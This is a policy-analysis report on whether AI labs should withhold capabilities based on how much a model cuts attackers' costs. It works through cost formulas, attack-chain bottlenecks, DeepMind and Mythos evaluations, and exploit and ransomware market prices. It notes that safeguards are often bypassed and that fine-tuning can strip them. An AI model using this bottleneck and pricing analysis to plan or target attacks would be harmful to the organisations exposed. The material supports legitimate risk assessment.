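# How attacker costs should shape which AI capabilities labs withhold

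## Background: releasing, withholding and two rules for deciding

A company that trains a new AI model has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, give it to a few vetted customers, offer it to the public as an online service, or publish it for anyone to download. Some models, especially those good at finding weaknesses in software, are useful to criminals and spies as well as to everyone else. The company may decide to withhold such a model, which means keeping it, or one of its capabilities, from some or all users, temporarily or permanently.

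AI companies (labs) can decide when to withhold a capability in two broad ways. They can judge how good the model is at the dangerous task, or how much it reduces the money, computing power, expertise and time an attacker needs. The two approaches often lead to the same decision, but not always. Most of the evidence on them comes from computer security, with a smaller part from biology.

### Forms of release

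*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms are enough to discuss withholding, because they differ mainly in how much the lab can still see and take back.

When a lab keeps a model for internal use only, nobody outside the company can query it, and outsiders may not know it exists. The lab can log every use and switch the model off. The remaining risk is theft, because anyone who steals the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, has a working copy and can remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, lists no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

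Trusted access means giving a restricted capability only to vetted users. The model normally stays on servers that the lab controls, so the lab can watch what these users do and cancel their accounts. But Solaiman notes that the lab cannot fully monitor whether users share passwords or screens. Letting vetted users download the weights is less secure, since any of them can pass the files on. Early stages of a release can also leak. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a hosted version, and the weights were out 12 days later. Some labs use trusted access to create a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does.

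Anyone can sign up for a public service and use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets customers' own programs send requests to the model). The operator of an API can monitor requests, limit their rate, check who users are and block them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). When somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the lab can send out a fix that reaches everyone at once. But attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Thieves also steal API keys. And where a lab lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), this can undo the safety training, sometimes without the customer intending it.

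Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Once a lab releases them, it cannot recall them, see what people do with copies on their own machines, or make anyone install an update. Users can remove the safeguards with further training. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual misusers but not determined ones. The remaining barrier is the cost of running the model, which varies enormously. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more even in a slimmed-down format, though users can rent them. Small models derived from R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, run on a personal computer.

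Arguments about withholding often focus on open weights because a lab cannot take back weights it has published, while a lab that has withheld too much can release more later.

### The parts of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs to turn the first into the second, which can take a lot of work. The research institute Epoch AI treats finding a weakness and building something that uses it as separate capabilities, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Many older tests asked a model only to show that a flaw was real and reachable, which does not establish that anyone could do harm with it. For example, an Anthropic model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini, Cheng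 and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Once the maker knows about the flaw but many users haven't installed the fix, it is called an N-day. N-days also matter to attackers because many organisations are slow to update.

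An exploit is seldom the whole attack. The attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, from reconnaissance to the final effect. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, work with a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

1. reconnaissance, or studying the target
2. weaponisation, or preparing the malicious code
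3. delivery
4. exploitation
5. installation
6. command and control, or keeping a connection to the compromised machine
7. actions on objectives, meaning the theft or sabotage that was the point of the exercise

The bottleneck is the step that accounts for most of the chain's cost or most of its failures. This step differs from one kind of attack to another.

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's speed or success that comes from using a model. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish capability uplift, which lets people launch sophisticated attacks they could not launch before, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers carry out more attacks and do so faster. A model can greatly increase throughput without teaching attackers anything new.

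### The two rules

Under the first rule, the capability rule, a lab withholds a capability if the model performs above a fixed level on a dangerous task. The lab chooses the task and the level, then tests the model. Labs' own safety policies mostly work this way. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the policy requires safeguards or a halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such thresholds as the usual way for developers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The result depends only on the model being tested, so the existence of other AI systems doesn't affect it.

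Under the second rule, the cost rule, a lab withholds whatever makes attacks substantially cheaper than they already are. To apply it, the lab needs a rough estimate of the attacker cost curve, the relation between what an attacker spends and the chance that an attack succeeds. For a fixed chance of success, say one in two, C₀ is the cost of reaching it today and C₁ is the cost of reaching it with the new model. The lab then considers the ratio C₁/C₀, rather than comparing a test score with a threshold as it would under the capability rule. The further this ratio falls below 1, the stronger the case for withholding.

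C₀ depends on the baseline, which is the set of tools and costs the lab compares the release against. The baseline includes every substitute, meaning any other model, tool or hired expert that gives an attacker much the same capability. The cost rule is therefore related to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with available tools. Cost is only one part of that risk, because a cheaper attack is not necessarily more frequent or more damaging.

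Rodriguez and colleagues give the fullest statement of the reasoning behind the cost rule, which they call the cost collapse argument. Advanced attacks have traditionally needed so much time, skill and equipment that only well-funded groups could mount them. Discovering a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could sharply reduce the time, skill and equipment such stages require. To track this, they adapt the method used to measure inflation and assemble a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attack chains drawn from real incidents. They identify the bottlenecks in each chain, then test how far a model lowers the cost of those steps. They measure time to completion, success rate, the expertise a user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task against many targets. Together these measures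 should yield a score for the model's effect on attackers' costs. Using the framework to decide on releases would go beyond its stated purpose, which is to direct defences and evaluations.

Under the capability rule, the lab has to say where the level sits, and under the cost rule it has to say what counts as "substantially" and against which baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers use different baselines, and that if the baseline moves up with every release, total risk can rise without anybody noticing.

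Actual policies also mix the two rules. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and defines its lower categories by the amount of uplift. According to the framework, this avoids overstating risk based on "the presence of a particular capability alone". Testing whether a model uniquely enables a scenario already involves comparing it with substitutes.

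### Two invented cases

Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a common piece of business software and write a working exploit without help. This is professional-level work, well above the threshold in the lab's policy, so under the capability rule the lab withholds the model. But suppose a freelance specialist charges $3,000 for the same job, an open-weight model published the previous spring does it for $200 in computing costs, and the new model does it for $180. The new model saves an attacker only $20 over the open-weight one, so under the cost rule the lab has little reason to withhold it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that open models add minimal risk when they only repeat what is already cheap and accessible.

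Without the older model, however, the attacker's cheapest substitute would be the freelancer. Release would then cut the attacker's cost from $3,000 to $180, and a lab would withhold under either rule.

Suppose a model cannot find flaws or write exploits, and stays below the threshold on every security test the lab runs, but is good at reading and sorting documents. A gang that extorts small firms spends $1,000 on each victim, of which $800 pays people to search the stolen files for whatever the firm would least like to see published. The model does that part for $5. The cost per victim drops to $205, so a budget of $100,000 covers more than 480 victims instead of 100, provided that the gang can find that many and handle the rest of the work. The lab would release this model under the capability rule, but the cost rule gives it a reason to withhold it. That decision is difficult because law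 firms and accountants also want to buy a model that reads and sorts documents.

### Two precedents

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated spam. Cost was already part of the argument. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that such technologies were "reducing the cost of generating fake content". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It released the full version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was reasoning from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already public, and the last step up looked small. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's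 text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the largest version already public.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that access went to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. Anthropic meant the restricted release to give defenders a head start. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is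 too dangerous to release* suggests that scarce computing power and a wish to protect the company's lead may also have played a part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments.

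## What an attack costs and which step sets the price

The cost rule depends on the attacker cost curve, which relates spending to the chance of success. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured a small part of such a curve. They gave AI models 39 hacking exercises from security competitions and counted an exercise as solved only if the model's computing bill stayed under a cap. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model, solved 76.1% of them with a cap of $0.80 per exercise and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. The curve flattens as spending rises. A solved exercise cost $1.03 on average at the lower cap, but each additional one solved at the higher cap cost about $4.60.

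### What attackers pay for

Skilled labour usually costs a real attacker much more than computing. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

Scarce expertise limits attackers separately from the cost of labour, because an attacker can have money and still find nobody able to do the work. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually also learn a professional code, which is why doctors rarely murder people. Ready-made tools give people the ability without the training. Schneier offers no figures, but if he is right, the people held back by a lack of expertise are more likely than experts to want to do harm.

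The time an attack takes to prepare matters apart from the wages paid during it. CNAS attributes the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to the need to plan and synchronise them long in advance. The software's maker may also find and fix a zero-day flaw before the attacker is ready to use it.

Attackers also need tools, such as servers, malware and stolen passwords, many of which they can buy at market prices. They also risk being caught. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that an attack on computer systems shared by many banks invites identification, police attention and retaliation, but it also describes some state attackers as nearly insensitive to cost. A criminal gang and an intelligence service weigh the same risk differently, so an attack has no single cost curve.

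### One-off costs and costs per target

An attacker pays some of these costs once and others for every victim. Someone who has developed an exploit, for example, can reuse it until people install the fix. If the one-off work costs F and each of n targets costs a further v, the average cost per target is F/n + v.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) similarly calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. This explains why criminals mostly leave rarely used software alone. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so attacking the smaller program rarely earns back the cost of the exploit. By contrast, the worms of 1999 to 2004 copied themselves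 from machine to machine, so once someone had written one, each additional victim cost almost nothing. An article in Lawfare cites an estimate that these worms caused over $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars.

Attackers have therefore had to choose between putting a lot of human effort into one rich target and running the same generic attack on everybody. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to weaken this trade-off, because a model can tailor an attack to each victim without adding much to v.

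### Repeated attempts

Many attacks are cheap to repeat. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is c/p. At $1,000 an attempt, raising p from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the expected cost of a success from $20,000 to $5,000. Keeping p at 0.05 and cutting the cost of an attempt to $250 would have the same effect. So a model that raises the success rate can make attacks much cheaper without lowering the cost of each attempt.

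The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so these numbers also give a cost curve. The attacker needs 14 attempts ($14,000) for at least an even chance of success when p is 0.05, but only 4 ($4,000) when p is 0.20. The ratio C₁/C₀ in the cost rule is then about 0.29.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that even a low success rate can be profitable when attempts are cheap and numerous, so an unreliable model can still be useful to criminals. Carlini and colleagues note that if one exploit in ten fails because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value.

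The formula depends on the attempts being independent. Against a single organisation they often aren't, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who then fix the flaw or block the attacker. The formula fits a gang working through thousands of similar firms better than it fits a spy who has to get into a particular ministry.

It also leaves out the risk of being caught. If each attempt carries a probability q of a loss L, the expected cost of a success becomes (c + qL)/p. With a 1% chance of losing $200,000, a $1,000 attempt really costs $3,000, and a success at p = 0.05 costs $60,000. A model that reduces the $1,000 to $100 then saves the attacker 30% per success instead of 90%. (This treats being caught as a fine. Prison would also put a stop to further attempts.)

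### Chains in which every step must succeed

If an attack needs every step to work, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, the attack has a 33% chance.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attack step that involve more than one technique. In an AND step, every technique has to work. In an OR step, the attacker can try them all and needs only one to work. In a CHOICE step, the attacker can try only one. With two independent techniques that work 40% and 30% of the time, the chance of completing the step is 12% under AND, 58% under OR and at best 40% under CHOICE. If a lab withholds help with the weaker technique and the attacker can no longer use it, an AND step becomes impossible,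 while an OR step still works 40% of the time.

Multiplying the estimated success rates of each step in an attack can give a badly wrong answer for the whole. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) list a chance of success for each step in taking over a company's network, from 0.50 for running malicious code to 1.00 for reconnaissance, and the product is 0.084. But their harm estimates use 0.60 for the same quantity, because Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate attack in 6 of 10 runs. They leave this sevenfold difference as an open question. The step estimates come from a model of ransomware attacks on small firms and the 0.60 from a controlled test with a fixed way in, so they may not describe the same attack. If an attempt costs $10,000, a success costs about $119,000 at a success rate of 0.084 and $17,000 at 0.60.

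The cost also depends on where the failures happen, because an attacker who fails early doesn't pay for the later steps. Suppose a $100 step works 10% of the time and is followed by a $10,000 step that works half the time. An attempt costs $1,100 on average, and one in 20 succeeds, so each success costs $22,000 on average. If the expensive step has to come first, that rises to $201,000.

### A worked example

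The table shows what happens to a hypothetical $100,000 operation against one company if a model makes one step ten times cheaper and the cost of the other steps stays the same.

| Step | Cost today | New total if this step costs a tenth | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | $70,000 | $37,000 | 63% |
| Reconnaissance | $10,000 | $91,000 | 9% |
| Initial access | $5,000 | $95,500 | 4.5% |
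| Movement inside the network | $10,000 | $91,000 | 9% |
| Cashing out | $5,000 | $95,500 | 4.5% |

Exploit development is the most expensive step, so a model makes the most difference there. Once a model has cut that cost tenfold, reconnaissance and movement inside the network become the largest expenses, at $10,000 each. A second tenfold cut to exploit development would reduce the total by only another 17%, and even with a free exploit the attack would still cost $30,000.

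The bottleneck also changes if the attacker can reuse the exploit. Spread over ten victims, the $70,000 spent on developing it comes to $7,000 each, and the average cost per victim is $37,000. Making reconnaissance ten times cheaper now cuts that average by 24%, while the same saving on exploit development cuts it by 17%. A model that writes exploits is therefore worth most to attackers with few targets, and gangs with many victims gain more from a model that does the routine work.

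The costs in the table are for an attack in which every step works the first time. Suppose initial access works on only one company in five, and each new company needs fresh reconnaissance. The attacker then spends an average of $75,000 on those two steps to get into one company, and the total rises to $160,000. A model that raised the success rate to one in two would save the attacker $45,000, even though initial access costs only $5,000 a try. A step can therefore be a bottleneck because it often fails, not only because it is expensive.

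Hacking skill doesn't help much with cashing out. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a study of fraud on online platforms, finds that organised fraudsters channel their takings through a few points because spreading the money out is expensive. If a model cut the cost of every step except cashing out by 90%, the $100,000 operation would cost $14,500, and cashing out would account for about a third of that.

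### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the bottlenecks in real attacks. They started with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and added incident records from Google's security staff and its subsidiary Mandiant. From these they chose seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, or flooding a service with traffic
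- interception of communications
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They favoured attacks that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, so the set isn't a neutral sample of cybercrime.

Next, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out which phases cost the most. Besides going through Mandiant's records, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources a colleague of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax breach. They converted the days of work into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

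| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

No phase accounts for as large a share of the cost as exploit development does in the invented example. If weaponisation became ten times cheaper, the average attack would cost about 32% less. To halve the cost, a model would have to make reconnaissance ten times cheaper too. A single case can also shift the averages. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the share for actions on objectives falls to 11%.

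These estimates come from a few people at one rich company and cover some of the most damaging attacks on record, so they may not apply to an ordinary ransomware gang. Pricing the work at a Google salary also assumes that the attacker can hire someone at that level. For an attacker who can't, the expert phases are more of an obstacle than their share of the cost suggests.

For the third stage, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 unpublished challenges from the testing firm Pattern Labs, chosen to cover the bottleneck skills, and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model could issue 30 commands per challenge. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard, for a total of 11. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and identification, 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It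 often got the syntax of a command wrong, or used generic strategies when a problem needed a specific idea.

These skill groups don't match the phases exactly, but the comparison is still useful. Avoiding detection matters most during installation and command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the cost in the survey. The model was therefore best at something attackers spend relatively little on. The framework's last stage was supposed to turn such results into a score for cost reduction. For Gemini, Rodriguez and colleagues published solve rates and a heat map of potential savings, but a lab can't determine from a solve rate alone how many days or dollars an attacker would save.

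The Gemini scores are out of date, and so is the verdict that models mainly add speed and scale without enabling breakthroughs. Google kept using challenges from this benchmark, and a later model crossed the company's early-warning threshold for cyber uplift, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also reached that threshold, but not the critical level above it, according to a Google document that ConductAtlas reproduces. Claude Mythos Preview's zero-day exploits in April 2026 went far beyond anything in the 2025 results.

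The cost survey is less dated because it describes attacks without AI. But it can't serve as today's baseline, since attackers can now substitute AI models for some of that labour. The method is also still in use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks where AI could meaningfully help attackers.

### Do defenders depend on a shortage of attackers?

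If a shortage of experts is what limits attacks, that shortage protects organisations that have done little to protect themselves. Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, an essay from a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of a targeted attack by experts because the few people who could carry one out have more valuable targets. Large companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

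Irregular argues that AI undermines this protection well before it can run an entire attack on its own. A model only has to speed up the steps that used to require a specialist, while a person directs the rest. More attackers can then go after more targets. Defenders get better tools too, but they have to review every change and investigate every alert, while an attacker can pick the weakest point. Kassianik and colleagues found some support for such an imbalance. When they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget on a set of security investigations, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. But the tasks were to work out what had happened after a break-in, so the result is little evidence about finding and fixing flaws beforehand.

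The argument holds better for some targets than for others. One test is whether attacking a target would become worthwhile if expert labour were almost free.

A shortage of expertise is often what protects obscure software and neglected devices. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran vulnerability researcher, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that a "scarcity of elite attention" has shielded such systems. The best researchers study browsers, because a browser exploit brings money and status, and nobody spends months on the routers and printers in a regional hospital. These devices are also hard to fix, since somebody may have to drive to the site to update them. David Manheim makes a similar point in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* about unpatched email servers and internet-connected toys. But some of those toys hold nothing worth stealing, so cheap expertise won't make them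 worth attacking unless they offer a way into something more valuable.

The scarcity of experts may spare Irregular's small software company a tailored attack, but it doesn't protect small firms in general from attack. Murray and colleagues include ransomware against small businesses among their scenarios for a world without AI. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that organisations with low to medium use of digital technology already face more attacks than highly digital ones, apparently because they are cheaper to attack. AI might change the quality of attacks on these firms as well as the number.

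Attacks on browsers and phones depend much more on engineering. Ptacek expects trouble for Chrome, iOS and Android, but worries less about them because their makers have money and expert staff, and the products update automatically. One of the researchers he consulted doubted that the change would come as easily as he predicts, because layers of defence keep exploits difficult even when flaws are easy to find. Agents that supply cheap expert labour can work through these layers too, which weakens the protection but doesn't remove it.

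Other targets are safe mainly because a successful break-in wouldn't be profitable. *Security* (2018), a paper on when to retire old defences, reports that the theft of account passwords became less common after services introduced two-factor authentication and location checks. It also warns that attacks may be absent because the defence is working or because they are unprofitable for some other reason. Counting attacks can't always show which. For the same reason, a lab can't look for targets that nobody attacks and assume that a cheaper model would expose them.

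Strong technical defences and the threat of retaliation give most criminals reason to avoid attacking the computer systems that banks share. They do little to discourage a government that wants to disrupt another country's economy and is willing to pay whatever the attack costs. Such a government can already afford the experts, so a model that saves it their wages has little effect on whether it attacks, though it could still shorten the preparation.

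## What attackers pay in criminal and exploit markets

Rodriguez and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack from the days of expert work it would take. But an attacker can also buy much of that work ready-made. Brokers trade exploits, hackers sell access to companies they have already broken into, and developers rent out malware by the month. An attacker who can buy a step for $500 has no reason to spend $5,000 doing it themselves, so market prices could help estimate the attacker cost curve. However, most published figures are asking prices or offers rather than completed sales.

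### Exploits for phones, browsers and servers

Exploit brokers buy zero-day exploits from their developers and resell them, mostly to governments. Several publish the prices they offer, and TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compares these lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5–7 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone, meaning one that works without the owner doing anything. It offered $5 million for the Android equivalent and $2–3 million for an attack on Chrome that needs one click. Brokers pay much less for exploits in edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet.

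The table lists these offers alongside older ones. The figures for 2012 and 2015 come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices. CERT-EU, the computer security team of the EU institutions, recorded the 2019 offers (CERT-EU, 2019). The 2024 offers come from *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026).

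| Date | Whose figure | iPhone | Android | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Market estimate in Forbes | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | $80,000–200,000 |
| 2015 | Zerodium (broker) | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | – |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | up to $5 million | up to $3 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $2–3 million |

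Crowdfense's lowest offer for an iPhone exploit in 2024 was 20 times the top estimate for 2012, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because the buyers and their technical requirements changed. People in the industry attribute the rise to better defences, which make exploits harder and slower to build. CERT-EU suggested the same reason when Zerodium first offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits.

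US court records show what one broker agreed to pay for hacking tools. Peter Williams, an executive at the defence contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight tools from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, between 2022 and 2025. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, he signed a separate contract for each tool, including contracts for $2 million, $500,000 and about $240,000. Operation Zero generally paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and the rest in instalments if the code kept working.

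In September 2023, Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits, according to *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023). The $2 million contract signed that December was consistent with that offer, so an advertised price can be genuine. *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that brokers usually pay only 30–70% of their advertised maximum, and calculates that Williams received about $162,000 per exploit. That average is probably too low, because it divides $1.3 million by eight and the court documents give $1.3 million as the minimum for his upfront payments. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, or about $500,000 per tool.

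Exploits on criminal forums are cheaper and often target business software and websites. The security company Kaspersky found 547 adverts to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine averaged $100,000, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes a zero-day in Joomla, a program for running websites, with an asking price of $80,000 in May 2026.

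It is hard to know how many of these exploits exist. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied adverts for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026 and found that some deals closed within six hours. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that only a quarter of the adverts claimed that the exploit worked on current versions of the software. *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (CNews, 2026) reports that 77% of the advertised flaws never received a public description, which could mean that the flaws were real but stayed secret, or that they never existed.

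### Access to companies, rented tools and ransoms

Criminals don't always need an exploit, because they can buy access to a company's network from an initial access broker, a hacker who breaks in and sells that access.

Published average prices for this access vary widely. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports an average asking price of $113,275 across five forums in the second half of 2025, compared with $2,726 a year earlier. But the earlier survey covered only three forums, and one of the two additions, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. On RAMP, an invitation-only forum where two sellers wrote 79% of the adverts, the average was about $6,400. Prices on another forum, Breached, halved.

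The company Darkweb IQ found that the average fell steeply instead, from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average of $671 for 2025, which would fit that decline. Rapid7's average is over 250 times Darkweb IQ's latest figure. The lower figures are probably closer to the price of an ordinary victim, since a few adverts with very high prices can distort an average.

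The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis traced about $14 million in completed cryptocurrency payments to access brokers in 2025 and $820 million to ransomware groups, so attackers spent less than two cents on access for every dollar of ransom. The true share may be higher, because Chainalysis can count only payments to accounts it has identified. At $439 for access, an attacker who collected the median ransom of $59,565 from one victim in 135 would cover the price of access to all of them, though not the cost of the rest of the attack.

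Ransomware groups often divide the work between operators, who write the malware and run the payment site, and affiliates, who carry out the attacks. In 2024 US prosecutors alleged that the developer of LockBit, one of the largest groups, typically took 20% of each ransom and left the affiliate 80%. On the median payment, the developer's share would be about $11,900, or 27 times the price of access. The affiliate owes this share only if the victim pays, so it needs little money to start. A model that wrote equally good ransomware could save the affiliate up to a fifth of each ransom, but it wouldn't make failed attempts any cheaper.

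Sellers of phishing kits and malware usually charge by subscription. In 2024 the French security company Sekoia found Tycoon 2FA, a kit for stealing logins, on sale from $120 for ten days of access. The security company ESET reported in 2025 that criminals paid $250 to $1,000 a month for Lumma Stealer, which copies passwords from infected computers. Criminal chatbots have similar prices. In July 2023 the security company Netenrich found FraudGPT advertised for $200 a month or up to $1,700 a year. All of these are list prices. The chatbot price is an especially weak guide to what such help is worth, because buyers can't easily tell a specially trained model from a renamed ordinary one, and open-weight models are a free alternative.

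### Why a price is not a cost

Pesoli and colleagues list five influences on the price of an exploit: how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce it is, how exclusive the sale is, the legal risk, and what substitutes are available. Production cost affects the price by limiting supply, but doesn't determine it.

Williams's tools are an extreme case. They cost him almost nothing because he stole them, and his buyer promised him over $4 million for them. He estimated that the sale of just two had cost his employer about $35 million.

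Buyers can value the same work very differently. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version, but eventually dropped that condition and paid $50,000. Exclusivity also adds to the price. Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it paid $39,000 to $45,000 each for exploits that the seller could resell, and $80,500 for an exclusive one. These were for different Adobe programs, so exclusivity may not explain the whole gap. Brokers take a commission of around 15%.

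Part of an exploit's price pays for secrecy and legal risk. Google, which wants to fix the flaws, paid its record reward for an Android exploit chain, $605,000, in 2022, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Crowdfense, whose customers want the flaws kept secret, offers up to $5 million for an Android attack. Sellers who break the law also need compensation for the risk of prison. Williams was sentenced to 87 months and had to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

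In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. Once a developer had found a usable flaw, turning it into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, 22 working days cost about $44,000. That figure excludes the search for the flaw and any failed projects. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, so a buyer could expect years of use and would pay for that.

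Fraud makes asking prices even harder to interpret. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, examined chat channels where people sold stolen bank logins for a small fraction of the money in the accounts. It reasoned that anyone who could easily empty an account would do that instead of selling it cheaply, so either the money is hard to extract or the seller is cheating. It argued that cheats act as a tax on every deal and drive skilled criminals into closed groups, leaving the open channels to beginners and the people who rob them. RAND's *Markets for Cybercrime Tools and Stolen Data* (Ablon, Libicki and Golay, 2014), which drew on interviews with experts, also found that the better markets vet their members. The most dependable goods may therefore sell at prices that researchers never see.

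Buyers can factor fraud into the price they expect to pay. If a fraction f of sellers take the money and deliver nothing, a genuine product with an asking price of P costs P/(1 − f) on average. If half the sellers cheat, a product listed at $5,000 costs an average of $10,000.

### Has AI changed prices or volumes?

If AI makes exploits cheaper to produce, their prices should fall or people should use more of them. But growing demand or better defences could hold prices up. Suppose a model halves the work of finding and exploiting each flaw, but breaking into a better-protected phone now takes four flaws instead of two. An exploit for the phone then takes as much work as before, so its price may not change.

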